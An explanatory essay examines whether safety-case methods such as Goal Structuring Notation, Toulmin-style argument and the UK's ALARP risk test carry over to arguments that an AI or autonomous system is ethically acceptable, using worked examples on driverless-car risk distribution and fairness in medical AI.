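# Ethics assurance and safety assurance: what safety-case methods can and cannot do for claims that an AI system is ethically acceptable

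## What a safety case is and how it came to be used for ethics

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in Britain's nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries write safety cases to satisfy both regulators and themselves. Since 2017 several research groups, most of them British, have proposed using the same form of argument to conclude that it is ethically acceptable to use a particular AI system in a particular place. They hope it will support ethical claims in the way engineers believe it supports safety claims.

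### How the argument works

*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2023) defines assurance as providing justified confidence in a property of a system. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system has that property in a stated context. A safety case is an assurance case in which the property is acceptable safety.

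*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a safety case from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which limits the safety claim to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". A safety case for a drone inspecting pipelines at sea therefore does not cover the same drone flying above a football crowd.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British network of safety engineers, gives a small example about a hypothetical insulin pump in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The top-level claim, which the whole case exists to support, is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. This claim is too loose to argue about on its own, so the example adds context: definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use", the pump's design documents, and details of the patients and the places where they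 will use it. The strategy, or line of reasoning from the claim to whatever supports it, is to go through the credible hazards one at a time.

The Club doesn't name the hazards, but suppose there are two: the pump delivers too much insulin, or it stops without the patient noticing. Each hazard yields a sub-claim, a narrower statement that supports the one above. One sub-claim might be that the pump cannot exceed the prescribed dose in any hour, and the other that an alarm wakes the patient within a minute of a stoppage. Evidence supports the sub-claims, perhaps bench tests in which engineers tried to force an overdose and a trial of the alarm on sleeping patients. The safety case also includes stated assumptions, which are accepted without support. The most important is that the list of hazards is complete. If the battery can overheat and nobody thought of it, the pump may be dangerous even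 if both sub-claims are true.

The Club does address one worry about its pump, that a patient might tamper with the device so that the design documents no longer describe it. It replies that there are no reports of tampering by this patient group, which is generally considered responsible, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect an alteration. Tampering may have gone unreported, so the argument depends mostly on the checks. Readers can see this because the Club states the two replies separately, and much of the enthusiasm for assurance cases comes from experiences of this kind.

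### Goal Structuring Notation and Toulmin

Engineers often draw such a case as a diagram, and a widely used format is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, claims ("goals") are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms, items of evidence ("solutions") are circles, and assumptions are ovals marked with an A. Arrows with solid heads point from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to its context. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

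Researchers at the University of York devised GSN in the early 1990s, on a project whose partners included Rolls-Royce and British Aerospace. The partners needed to set out their reasoning at several levels of detail, according to *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study published by the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's assessment of university research. To meet this need, the York group combined a software engineering method for breaking goals into smaller goals with the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument.

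Toulmin thought formal logic a poor guide to how people justify claims in a courtroom, a laboratory or a moral dispute. In a well-known example from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. Harry's birthplace is the data, and his nationality is the claim. The step from data to claim relies on a warrant, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The nationality statutes support the warrant and are its backing. The claim fails if, for instance, both of Harry's parents were foreigners, and Toulmin called such an exception a rebuttal.

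In the insulin pump case, the bench tests are the data. The warrant, which is easy to overlook, is that a pump will work the same way on a patient as it does on the bench. GSN has one box for the strategy that links claims to sub-claims and another for justifying that strategy. But the basic notation links a claim to its evidence with only an arrow, so an author who wants to state the warrant has to add it.

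Engineers still talk about these arguments in terms that match Toulmin's "presumably". Porter and colleagues quote with approval the view that an assurance case gives "defeasible reasons for believing that a claim is true". Unlike a valid proof from true premises, defeasible support can be overturned by new evidence or a good objection. Ten thousand uneventful bench tests are a good reason to trust the pump, but a single confirmed overdose in a patient's home removes much of that support. A specific ground for doubt like this is called a defeater, and the 2021 version of GSN lets reviewers draw defeaters into the diagram next to whatever they challenge.

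The Club says plainly that using GSN does not establish that the claims in a diagram are true. The diagram's author asserts that the sub-claims are enough to establish the claim above them, and the reader has to decide whether to agree.

The safety case's roots in Toulmin's work make it somewhat promising for ethics, because Toulmin had moral argument in mind from the start and nobody expects a proof that a use of AI is right. But people reviewing an ethical claim may disagree about which outcomes are bad as well as whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers reviewing an insulin pump disagree about whether the tests were good enough, but hardly ever about whether an overdose is bad.

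### Accidents, complexity and regulators

British industry took up safety cases largely in response to disasters. The nuclear industry was first, in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The best-known disaster was the explosion and fire that destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil production platform, on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in his 1990 report, and the government accepted all of them, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*.

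The results included regulations that required the operator of every offshore installation in British waters to submit a safety case. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, described the new regime in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Operators had to show that they had adequate systems for managing safety and that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable. HSE's specialists assessed each case and decided whether to accept it. From 30 November 1995, running an installation without an accepted case was unlawful.

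The regime moved much of the work from the regulator to the company. Under prescriptive rules, the state specifies the means, as in a 1989 regulation on emergency pipeline valves issued in the months after Piper Alpha. A goal-based regime instead sets a goal and requires the company to argue that it has met it. The rationale, as Habli and colleagues explain it, is that whoever builds and runs a fast-changing technology knows best how to make it safe, and detailed rules would lag behind.

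Growing complexity has also led industries to adopt safety cases. Porter and colleagues give the example of cars, where the international standard ISO 26262 requires a safety case because the electronics and their supply chains have become so complex. Safety cases then spread to high-rise residential buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The most recent adopters are developers of the most capable AI models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

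It is harder to say how much good this has done. HSE's interim evaluation found that managers were broadly in favour and workers more confident, and it found evidence of a substantial fall in risk, at a cost to industry of £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995. But the cause was difficult to isolate. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Thirty years later Habli and colleagues, who favour the method, still report critics' complaint that it lacks robust evidence of effectiveness, and they accept that industries adopt it on "face validity", meaning that it looks as though it should work. People who apply safety cases to ethics are therefore using a respected method whose effects have not been measured well.

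### From safety to ethics

The form of an assurance case can be used for properties other than safety. The Safety-Critical Systems Club mentions security cases. In *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, the UK's Ministry of Defence gives a sample top-level claim that a system is tolerably safe and performs well environmentally. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains in *Annexe 5* that an assurance case can cover whatever qualities of an AI system need assuring. An ethics case is an assurance case for an ethical property. Its proponents also call it an "ethics assurance case" or "ethical assurance case".

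Menon and Alexander made an early proposal of this kind in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). A driverless car might lower the total risk on the roads while leaving one group of road users with an unfair share of the remaining risk, to which they may never have consented. Menon and Alexander considered a safety case deficient if it ignored the ethics of such trade-offs, and they proposed supplementing it with an "ethics case", an idea they developed further in 2019. In *Ethical Assurance* (2021), Burr and Leslie, of the UK's Alan Turing Institute, widened the range of properties to include fairness, accountability, sustainability and explainability. They held that an ethics case has moral legitimacy only if affected people help make it. The institute's method and software, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), are still used, including for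 purposes other than ethics. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies them to a computer model of UK airspace.

In March 2022 Porter, Habli and colleagues circulated the first version of PRAISE, the University of York's principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern. An argument pattern is a reusable template for building cases for particular systems. PRAISE's top-level claim is that using the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. Three years later the York group's BIG Argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) made PRAISE the basis of the ethics argument inside a larger safety case for AI.

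Over these eight years, proposals have related ethics to safety in different ways. Menon and Alexander put the ethics case alongside the safety case. PRAISE makes safety part of an ethical claim, under the principle of avoiding unjustified harm, while the BIG Argument makes ethical reasoning part of a safety claim. A regulator who accepts a BIG safety case therefore accepts a conclusion about safety that takes other values into account, but has not necessarily agreed that anyone ought to use the system.

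### What proponents claim, and the test of transfer

Porter and colleagues give several reasons for thinking the method suits ethics. They write that its explicitness "enables scrutiny, discussion, debate, and continued improvement", which they consider important for keeping a system acceptable over the long term. They expect a case to combine many kinds of evidence in one framework, from audits of training data to impact assessments. They also expect people from different disciplines to be able to work on a case together, because they consider assurance cases "clear and accessible to the observer without specialist knowledge".

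*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) repeats all of this, but says that explicitness itself makes a case understandable to non-specialists. This stronger claim is doubtful, because writing out every assumption helps a critic but may overwhelm a newcomer. The agreement between the two papers is weak evidence, since they share three authors and the later paper cites the earlier one for the point. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says GSN improves comprehension among "key stakeholders", but its examples are all specialists: developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities.

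Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify safety cases for advanced models by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, while omitting much of what those industries do. If none of the techniques are carried over, they argue, the record is no reason to use the method. This argument applies even more strongly to ethics cases, which change the property being assured from safety to ethical acceptability, as well as the technology.

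One can apply the demand to each part of the safety-case method separately. A part transfers if it serves the same function for an ethical claim as it does for a safety claim. It transfers with changes if it serves that function only after someone alters it or adds to it. It does not transfer if its form survives but it no longer serves that function. Being able to diagram an ethical argument in GSN does not show that a part transfers, because GSN can represent any argument, good or bad. The test compares how well a part works for ethics with how well it works for safety, so a part that works equally poorly for both still transfers.

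In the insulin pump case, for example, authors who have dealt with every hazard on a complete list have some justification for calling the pump safe. An ethics case for the same pump might replace the hazards with a list of concerns, such as the price, the privacy of the patient's glucose readings and the patient's control over the dose. The list transfers if working through it justifies the ethical claim in the same way. It transfers with changes if it does so only when, say, patients have helped to write it. It does not transfer if the authors can deal with every concern and still not know whether using the pump is acceptable, perhaps because each remedy made some other concern worse.

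## The standard to be met: "acceptably safe" and "ethically acceptable"

In Britain, the people who write a safety case rarely decide how safe "acceptably safe" is. Parliament set the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts have interpreted that phrase, and regulators have turned the interpretation into guidance and a few numerical limits. Engineers usually call the resulting test ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

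### ALARP step by step

The numerical limits go back to a dispute over a nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the public inquiry in 1986, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE later recounted his view that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. HSE published guidelines for nuclear power in 1988, and its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended them to workplace risks in general. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety, still works from the 2001 framework, according to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

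An assessor first estimates the yearly risk of death to a hypothetical person, such as the worker or neighbour most at risk from the hazard. The estimate falls into one of three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
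| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may go ahead if the company has made the risk ALARP and keeps it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though the company must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and offers them only for risks of death. It also admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the argument is therefore about the middle region, where the outcome depends on what "reasonably practicable" means.

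The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court told owners to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner may omit a precaution only if the owner can prove a "gross disproportion" between the two. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million is grossly disproportionate if it saves five employees from bruised knees, but plainly required if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people.

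In harder cases, a company can compare a measure's costs and benefits in money. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* explains that the company divides the cost of the measure by the value of the harm it would prevent, then compares the result with a "disproportion factor". Suppose a barrier costs £2 million and would prevent harm valued at £500,000, a ratio of four. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the company could refuse to build it if the factor were three, but would have to build it if the factor were ten, ONR's starting point for high risks. No court has said what factor makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE does say that whether a particular company can afford the measure is irrelevant.

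Companies often don't need to do the calculation. HSE says that in most situations inspectors compare a company's precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE has already worked out with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. A company that wants to do something different must show that its measures control the risk at least as well.

### The values inside the safety standard

Still, "acceptably safe" is partly a value judgement. HSE says that the boundaries between the regions reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders". For example, the limits allow a worker to run ten times the risk that others may impose on a member of the public, presumably because the worker is paid and has some choice. HSE also treats one accident that kills ten people as worse than ten accidents that kill one person each, on the grounds that society does.

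The limit for large accidents has an openly political origin. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. It derived its criteria for such accidents from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, the operators made improvements, and ministers then judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. Measuring the risk could not have shown engineers that it was low enough.

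HSE sets out the moral theories it is combining. An equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, and this produces the upper limits. A utility-based criterion compares the costs and benefits of each precaution, and it dominates below those limits. HSE thought neither was satisfactory alone, because strict equity can lead to precautions whose cost is out of all proportion to their benefit, and pure utility sets no limit on the risk to any one person. It published a draft of its compromise in 1999 and revised it after receiving more than 150 responses, and anyone writing a safety case can simply cite the result.

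The compromise can change. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the reviewers also wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate", partly because a court had called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reports that some promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

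People argue in reviews, courts and Parliament about how strict the safety standard should be and who should set it. Meanwhile, a company writing a safety case applies whatever test is in force.

### The same death toll, different victims

ALARP reduces the total risk from a system, and the upper limits cap the risk to any one person, but both leave plenty of room to move risk from one person to another. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander point out that several designs of the same vehicle can all be ALARP and yet spread the risk differently, because precautions interfere with each other. A more sensitive detector is less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to make the car brake for an object that isn't there, which can also cause a collision. When more than one design meets the legal test, choosing between them means choosing who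 will bear the risk. They add that, outside the nuclear industry, many safety guidance documents contain little guidance on how to choose.

In an invented example, human drivers in a city kill seven passengers and three pedestrians a year. A company could replace their cars with driverless ones built to design A or design B. The two designs cost the same, and the cost of making either safer would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

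| | Passengers killed per year | Pedestrians killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Design A | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Design B | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the city has 200,000 passengers and another 200,000 people who only walk. A pedestrian's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 67,000 with human drivers or design A, and 1 in 40,000 with design B. All these risks are inside the tolerable region. Since the two designs also have the same total deaths and the same cost, ALARP gives no reason to prefer either.

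HSE does have a rule for precautions that shift risk between people, but it doesn't help the pedestrians. If the shifted risk comes from the same hazard, HSE tells companies to subtract it from the benefit. For example, the benefit of an extractor fan that blows fumes out of a workshop is the protection it gives workers minus the harm to the public outside. For design B, that means subtracting two extra pedestrian deaths from six fewer passenger deaths, which gives a net saving of four lives, the same as design A.

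HSE recognises that a low average risk can fall unfairly on children, old people or other vulnerable groups, and that society may refuse such a risk. But when companies should take such a concern into account, HSE expects regulations or official guidance to set out how, so the decision about fairness again belongs to the regulator.

Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that anyone who moves risk onto new people must justify doing so, even if total risk falls. One of their examples is a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. They ask developers to choose and document a "risk profile", a policy for deciding which risks to reduce first.

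Two of these profiles concern fairness, and they conflict. "Fairness in outcome" means a similar level of risk for everyone, which favours design A, with three deaths in each group. "Fairness in improvement" means a similar reduction in risk for everyone, and design A gives pedestrians no reduction. A third hypothetical design that killed five passengers and one pedestrian would meet this second aim by saving two lives in each group, for the same total of six deaths. Design B does badly on both profiles, but a developer who rejects it as unfair still has to say which kind of fairness they are applying and why.

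The complaint against design B also depends on passengers and pedestrians being different people. If the same 200,000 residents all rode and walked equally, each person's yearly risk would fall from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 33,000 under any of the designs, and nobody would be worse off. Assessing whether a design is ethically acceptable therefore requires knowing who rides and who walks, which a calculation of total deaths can leave out.

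### Reasonable rejection

Porter and colleagues offer a standard that does apply to such choices. In PRAISE, using a system is ethically acceptable if no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it in the intended context. An affected stakeholder is anyone who benefits, bears risk or loses control because of the system.

The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The theory holds that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. People test a principle by comparing the objections individuals could raise to it with those other individuals could raise to the alternatives. Scanlon assumes that everyone wants terms they can justify to one another, so losing an advantage is not enough on its own to justify rejecting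 a principle.

A pedestrian can object to design B because it makes walking more dangerous than it was before, provides no ride in return, and saves no more lives than design A. A passenger can object to A because B would be even safer for passengers, but the passenger is already much safer under A than with a human driver. Most people would probably find the pedestrian's objection stronger, and if so B fails the test.

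The verdict is less obvious if design A does not exist and the only alternative to B is to keep the human drivers. B adds 1 in 100,000 to each pedestrian's yearly risk of being killed and takes 3 in 100,000 off each passenger's. A pedestrian who insists on human drivers is asking every passenger to forgo a benefit three times as large as the pedestrian's own loss. Porter and colleagues would still refuse to deploy B as it stands. They borrow the idea of "problematic role combinations" from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, and conclude that no group should bear risk from a system without benefiting from it. The company might give pedestrians a benefit by paying for safer crossings, for example, but how much improvement would make up for an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed is a matter of judgement.

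Porter and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable rejection sets a higher threshold than much proposed regulation. When HSE calls a risk tolerable, it means "society as a whole" is willing to live with it in return for certain benefits, and it says explicitly that some individuals may disagree. Under reasonable rejection, however, one person with a good enough objection can defeat the claim that a system is ethically acceptable.

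Philosophers have often complained that the test depends entirely on the word "reasonably". To judge whether the pedestrian's objection is reasonable, one seems to need a prior view of what is fair, and then the test adds little. Contractualists can reply that it does exclude some arguments, such as adding up many people's trivial gains until they outweigh one person's grave loss. That is a fair defence of the theory, but two competent reviewers of an ethics case may still use the same definition and disagree about design B. Safety inspectors can also disagree about what is "gross", but they have court judgments, recognised good practice and ONR's factor of ten to narrow the gap. Nothing comparable exists yet for "reasonably reject". Porter and colleagues leave open what level of residual risk is tolerable for harms such as lost privacy or economic exclusion, and which constraints on a person's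 autonomy are "undue".

### Acceptance and acceptability

On Porter and colleagues' account, a company cannot avoid these difficulties by asking people what they think. Driverless taxis could be ethically unacceptable even if 90 per cent of residents welcomed them. Porter and colleagues use "reasonably reject" in a normative sense, so what matters is whether an objection would be justified, not whether anyone would raise it. A survey measures social acceptance, or people's attitudes, but ethical acceptability depends on whether there are good grounds for those attitudes.

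People may accept an arrangement that is not ethically acceptable, or reject one that is. Residents may welcome design B because nobody has told them that it makes walking more dangerous. Menon and Alexander suggest that the people most inclined to think driverless cars safer than human drivers may be the ones who will bear more of the risk, because they have less economic power. A manufacturer, on the other hand, might veto every arrangement that doesn't put its own profits first. Porter and colleagues worry about this kind of objector. Although PRAISE has experts and affected people negotiate the final distribution, they want an independent party present to keep powerful interests from dominating.

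Surveys and consultations are still useful. The philosopher Behnam Taebi argued in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (2017) that studies of acceptance and ethical analysis need each other. Studies of acceptance miss morally important features of a technology, especially when its risks fall on other countries or later generations. Ethical analysis done without the people concerned lacks information about what they value. In the invented city, only the pedestrians can say whether safer crossings would mean much to them.

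The safety standard relies more on acceptance than the ethical standard can. At Canvey Island, HSE based a limit on a risk that ministers had accepted. This is defensible because an accountable government made the decision after debate in Parliament. An ethics case cannot rely on popular approval in the same way, because its top-level claim is that the system deserves approval, whether or not it has it.

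### Can an ethics case borrow its standard?

A safety case is an argument that a system meets a standard other people have set. An ethics case must also include a defence of the standard itself. Readers of the insulin pump case never ask who decided how much risk is too much, but readers of an ethics case for design B may well ask why a pedestrian's objection should count for more than a passenger's, or why anything besides the total of six deaths should matter.

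PRAISE only partly answers them. Porter and colleagues include a supporting argument for their ethical principles, but their diagram treats the definition of "ethically acceptable" as context, like the description of the vehicle. A utilitarian who cares only about the number of deaths could agree with every statement in the case about who bears the risk and still deny that the distribution of risk affects whether the taxis are acceptable. Menon and Alexander prescribe no ethical position. Instead, developers state their own and argue that it complies with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where the car will run. Those norms may be unclear or unjust, so someone still has to argue that they are good enough.

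Safety is part of ethics, as Porter and colleagues argue, because avoiding harm is one of several ethical concerns. Every safety case therefore already makes an ethical claim, and ALARP is an ethical standard that people have become used to. HSE's own account of its reasoning supports this view. Safety cases and ethics cases both rest on values, but safety is the only area in which institutions with the authority to settle those values have settled most of them in advance. An ethics case can use ALARP and the risk limits for physical harm, but it cannot extend them to privacy, autonomy or the fair distribution of benefits merely because these are also ethical concerns.

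A stronger reply is that the law has settled some of those other values too. Menon and Alexander assume from the outset that developers comply with the Human Rights Act 1998. The Equality Act 2010 requires businesses that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers. A robo-taxi operator can cite that duty in its ethics case instead of arguing from first principles that the service should be open to wheelchair users. "Reasonable" is vague here, as it is in "reasonably practicable", but courts have interpreted both. Where such a law applies, the safety standard can be applied to ethics almost unchanged.

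However, the law gives only limited guidance here. The Human Rights Act mainly binds public authorities, so it applies to a private taxi company only indirectly. Equality law protects people on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, but not for being pedestrians. Unless most of the extra deaths under design B were of disabled people, for example, a company could probably choose B without breaching either Act. Compliance would show that the choice was lawful but would not weaken the pedestrians' objection.

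The standard therefore carries over to ethics with changes. Where a statute or an established limit applies, the author can cite it as a safety engineer would. Otherwise, the case needs an extra argument for why this standard is the right one, and that argument is open to challenge like the rest. For design B, the argument has to state which kind of fairness the company has adopted, what the pedestrians receive in return for the added risk, and why a pedestrian who understood all this would have no good reason to object.

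## How an ethics case is built: three designs

A company that calls its driverless taxis ethical could mean at least three things: that the taxis follow an ethical position the company has declared; that the service has one virtue, such as fairness; or that using the taxis in a particular city is ethically acceptable, all things considered. Any of these can be the top-level claim of an ethics case, but each needs a different argument, and a company can establish one without establishing the others.

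| Top-level claim | Example | What may still be wrong if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | The taxis put passengers' safety first, as the company promised | Putting passengers first may be unjust |
| One ethical property | The taxis detect pedestrians of every skin colour equally well | They may detect all of them badly, or film them without consent |
| Overall acceptability | Nobody affected could reasonably object to the service | Nothing ethical, on this definition |

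Two claims in Menon and Alexander's paper are easy to confuse. In the abstract, they promise a way to show that design decisions "reflect an identified ethical position". The top-level claim in their template is that the vehicle behaves, and continues to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate for its environment. A car designed to favour its passengers at everyone else's expense could reflect an identified ethical position without behaving in an ethically appropriate way.

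### Conformity to a declared position

Menon and Alexander's method mainly addresses the ethics of the car's behaviour, which they distinguish from the ethics of the engineers. Engineers have professional duties such as honesty and rigour, but engineers who fulfil them can still build a car that protects its passengers by endangering pedestrians.

Developers first state what they care about, then choose a risk profile, which is a policy for deciding which risks to reduce first. Engineers usually calculate a risk by multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood, which leaves out who suffers the harm, how far away or how much later it happens, and what causes it. Menon and Alexander want developers to consider these factors too, and their ten profiles prioritize different ones. Four of their examples show how an aim leads to a design decision.

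| Developers' aim | Risk profile | Possible design decision |
|---|---|---|
| Have fewer accidents, to protect the company's reputation | Likelihood: reduce the most common risks first | Drive more steadily, and accept that the car will occasionally miss an object |
| Have fewer fatal accidents, to limit insurance costs | Severity: reduce the most catastrophic risks first | Make object detection more sensitive, and accept less efficient driving |
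| Avoid being the first company whose car injures a child | Exposure: protect a particular group first | Give detecting and avoiding children priority over adults |
| Spare people outside the service area, who get no benefit from the cars | Global: reduce harm that happens at a distance | Choose routes that limit congestion at the edge of the area |

The company worried about its reputation and the one worried about insurance both act out of self-interest, but they would adjust the object detector in opposite directions. An engineer told only to reduce risk would not know which way to adjust it.

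Suppose instead that developers want fewer poor people to be hurt on the roads. Menon and Alexander suggest combining the exposure profile with fairness in outcome, because they expect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists to be poorer than the passengers of driverless cars. The developers then write testable requirements. To use invented figures, the car might have to detect a pedestrian 50 metres away at night in 999 of 1,000 trials, and it might be allowed to brake unnecessarily once every 500 kilometres. Engineers check both figures on a test track. A reviewer can trace the argument from the test results back through the requirements and the profile to the original aim, and look for steps that no longer serve that aim.

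The template for the written argument adapts four principles from the UK's defence safety standard, replacing safety requirements with ethical ones. Developers argue that they have defined the requirements, preserved their intent while breaking them into smaller ones, and met them. They also argue that they can identify and correct new behaviour that conflicts with the requirements, which matters if the car's software keeps learning after the car is on the road. Much of the evidence is already in the safety case, so the ethics case can refer to it.

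Because developers write down each step, readers can catch mistakes in the translation, and one of Menon and Alexander's examples seems to contain one. They assign the "time-critical" profile, which reduces immediate harms before later ones, to developers who care about the environment. But they suggest choosing a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now over one that may harm the environment later, which contradicts the profile. A reader can see this without deciding whether lungs or the environment should come first.

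This is both the attraction and the weakness of a conformity claim. Menon and Alexander allow developers to declare selfish positions, so that the case records the real reasons for a design and not only the presentable ones. They point out that a selfish motive can produce acceptable behaviour, such as a steady driving style that prevents minor collisions. But if a company declares "passengers first" and builds design B, which kills more pedestrians, its conformity claim is still true.

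The template supports only conformity unless it includes the sub-claim about complying with local norms, which Menon and Alexander expect selfish developers to find difficult to support. To support it, somebody has to judge whether "passengers first" is compatible with those norms, and the risk profiles don't help with that judgement. Menon and Alexander also leave open how developers should choose the right profile for a given situation.

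In *E-LENS* (2025), a more recent design, the top-level claim is that an AI model meets defined ethical requirements, and the argument traces these back to what users want. This is better than letting the developer declare the position alone. But if a taxi's users are its passengers, pedestrians have no part in writing the requirements, and a taxi that meets all of them may treat pedestrians badly.

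### One property: fairness

Burr and Leslie designed their method for claims about particular ethical properties. A project team repeats a cycle of reflection, action and justification from the first planning meeting until the system goes out of use. Their example is a hospital tool that uses machine learning to estimate which incoming patients are likely to get worse, so that staff can treat the most urgent cases first.

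The team first reflects on its goal. "This tool is fair" is too vague because it doesn't specify the kind of fairness. Burr and Leslie improve this to a claim that healthcare professionals' use of the tool in a formal healthcare setting can help advance health equity, and they define the tool, the setting and health equity. The team also considers how the tool might fail. For example, people who live far from a clinic or cannot afford to visit one may be missing from the medical records, so the tool would learn mainly from other people's illnesses. If the risks outweigh the benefits, the right decision may be to abandon the project.

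The team then acts on what it has found, for example by collecting more records from the missing groups, adding a mathematical constraint that makes the model treat groups more equally, and asking clinicians and social care workers who know the area to examine the data. Finally, it justifies the fairness claim by linking it to evidence of these actions and their results.

The last link needs a warrant. If tests show that the model satisfies the fairness constraint, this supports the claim that the tool is fair only if the constraint is a suitable definition of fairness for this hospital. Burr and Leslie suggest as the warrant that a representative group of stakeholders and experts chose the constraint after discussing it. In the insulin pump case, the corresponding warrant was that a pump works the same way on a patient as on the bench, which engineers could check by measuring pumps in patients'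 homes. The hospital can check that the group was representative and that the discussion took place, but no measurement can establish that the group chose the right kind of fairness.

The Alan Turing Institute developed these ideas into TEA. The institute and the University of York describe the TEA software as an open-source tool for building and sharing arguments about ethical principles and good practice. A TEA case has much the same parts as a case drawn in GSN. In a small example, the institute supports a goal about explainability with three property claims: users have enough training to interpret the system, the model is inherently interpretable, and accessible documentation helps users form explanations.

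The method does not favour any of the three top-level claims. The Alan Turing Institute calls TEA "neutral with respect to any particular goal", which is why *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* could apply it to a model of UK airspace. Knowing that a company has a TEA case therefore reveals little about the ethics of its product until one reads the case's goal.

Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) give a longer example in *Fair by design*, where they use TEA to set out an argument for the fairness of a real medical system. The system helps clinicians predict whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, for instance within six months. Kaas, Burr and colleagues object that research on fair AI often reduces fairness to a statistic and often considers it only when a system is nearly ready to use.

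Their example of the trouble with statistics is COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants. Others replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides were using recognised statistical definitions of fairness, so a developer could satisfy either one and call the software fair. The company behind COMPAS has not published the reasons for its choice of definition.

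Kaas and colleagues therefore spread the argument over the whole life of the diabetes tool. In the design phase, the team must show that it included suitably diverse people and looked for bias in its data. The researchers who built the tool used 42,000 of an initial 476,000 patient records. They filled gaps with averages, so a patient with no recorded body mass index got the average for the other patients. Kaas and colleagues say the case must justify this choice because the method used to fill gaps affects fairness. For example, if clinics weigh poorer patients less often, the averages will make those patients look more typical than they are.

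In the development phase, the case must justify the choice of model and of performance measures. The researchers chose algorithms that were common in diabetes research and used their software's standard measures, which were accuracy (the percentage of patients the model classifies correctly) and accuracy adjusted for chance. Neither measure compares one group of patients with another. Suppose the tool were right for 92 per cent of a group that made up nine-tenths of patients, and for 72 per cent of everyone else. Its overall accuracy would be 90 per cent, which would not reveal the difference between the groups.

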